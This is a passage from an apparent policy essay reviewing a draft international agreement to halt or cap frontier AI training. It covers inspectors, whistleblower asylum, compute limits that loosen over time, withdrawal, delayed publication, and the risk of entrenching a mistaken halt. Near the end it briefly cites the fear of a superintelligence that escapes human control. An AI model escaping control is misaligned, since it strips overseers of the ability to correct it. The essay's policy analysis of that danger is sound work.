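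That protection disappears if both states want leniency. They might agree to overlook breaches by each other's companies because both economies were benefiting. Scher and colleagues give the two states all the information the technical body has, while other members see only what the Council or Director-General chooses to share. The other members should therefore appoint the inspector general and receive the reports directly. They would have less power than the two states to act on the reports, but they share the danger and would not have agreed to overlook the breaches.

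Inspections also need informants. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, the IAEA relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to discover secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A researcher may still prefer to leave the country before speaking, because the ban would protect them only if the accused government respected it.

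### Renewal by default and limits that loosen on their own

Scher and colleagues give their agreement no end date, which seems right given that one senator's objection ended the American chemical-security programme. Even a short lapse could do permanent harm, because a developer could train a dangerous model during it, and the model would still exist after the agreement was revived.

An agreement that continues by default can still become less strict. If training methods improved threefold each year, a fixed limit on computing operations would allow 27 times as much effective training by the first three-yearly conference. The Director-General could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both states approved it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it resists short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the rule also lets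 one state block tighter limits, so the settlement could become more lenient without anyone voting for it.

A better default would lower the limit each year in line with measured improvements in training methods, unless the board voted to stop the reduction. The technical body would already have some of the necessary data from testing permitted models to see whether the limits needed revision. Exemptions, such as permission to exceed the limit for medical AI, could expire after three years unless the board renewed them.

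No default can keep a great power in a settlement it wants to leave. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the year's notice. Their draft also allows other states to use sanctions, cyberattacks or military force to prevent dangerous development. Attacking another nuclear power's data centres could start a catastrophic war, so the threat of force may not be credible. A custodian may help most by detecting a state's preparations to leave while there is still time to negotiate.

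### Publishing after a delay

Newer members of the American interest-rate committee debated less freely once they expected outsiders to read the transcripts. Delegates from rival states may worry more about what their own governments think. Letting those governments read the transcripts could discourage delegates from admitting that the other side has a point.

A custodian could promptly publish its decisions, the reasons for them and each state's vote. Naming states does little harm if their delegates are following instructions anyway. If independent experts sit on the board, their discussions should remain confidential until a fixed date, perhaps after they have left office.

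How long a custodian should wait before publishing technical details also depends on the settlement. When companies are free to improve their methods, a secret may lose most of its value within five years. Under a halt, an old training method could still be among the most dangerous. The custodian would then have to keep some details secret for as long as the halt lasts, and a second team of inspectors would have to check the evidence behind its published conclusions.

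### Could a protected custodian entrench a mistake?

Devices that protect a custodian from pressure may also protect a bad settlement. The limits might be far stricter than safety requires and delay valuable medical research for decades. The settlement might also rely on counting chips after the danger has moved to methods that need few of them. A custodian whose jobs and budget depend on the danger also has a reason to keep finding that it remains.

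Scher and colleagues acknowledge several of these drawbacks. Their agreement would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI, and governments could abuse its surveillance of researchers and data centres. They reply that the present race could concentrate far more power in whoever first built a superintelligence and could control it. They also argue that states can later lift a halt that proves unnecessary, but cannot undo a superintelligence that has escaped control.

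This reply is strong if a halt is reversible. But a government that has used the agreement to build a surveillance system may not dismantle it, and a long halt could encourage secret projects with worse safeguards than public ones. Under the consensus rule, a state that benefits from the halt could also refuse to end it even if the evidence showed it was no longer needed, and the other state could then only comply or withdraw.

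Designers can reduce this danger by protecting the custodian's money, staff and access to sites while leaving the member states free to change its mission openly. But under the draft, the two Council members could amend the whole agreement without any other state's consent. Also requiring support from a majority of the other members would make it harder for the two to strike a private bargain, but it would also make it harder to correct a mistaken limit.

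Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. The states could turn these into specific tests before the agreement starts. A panel whose members had no jobs or money at stake could then judge every three years whether AI had passed them, and the board would have to vote on its findings. If AI had passed and the board still kept the halt, each state that voted to keep it would have to publish its reasons.
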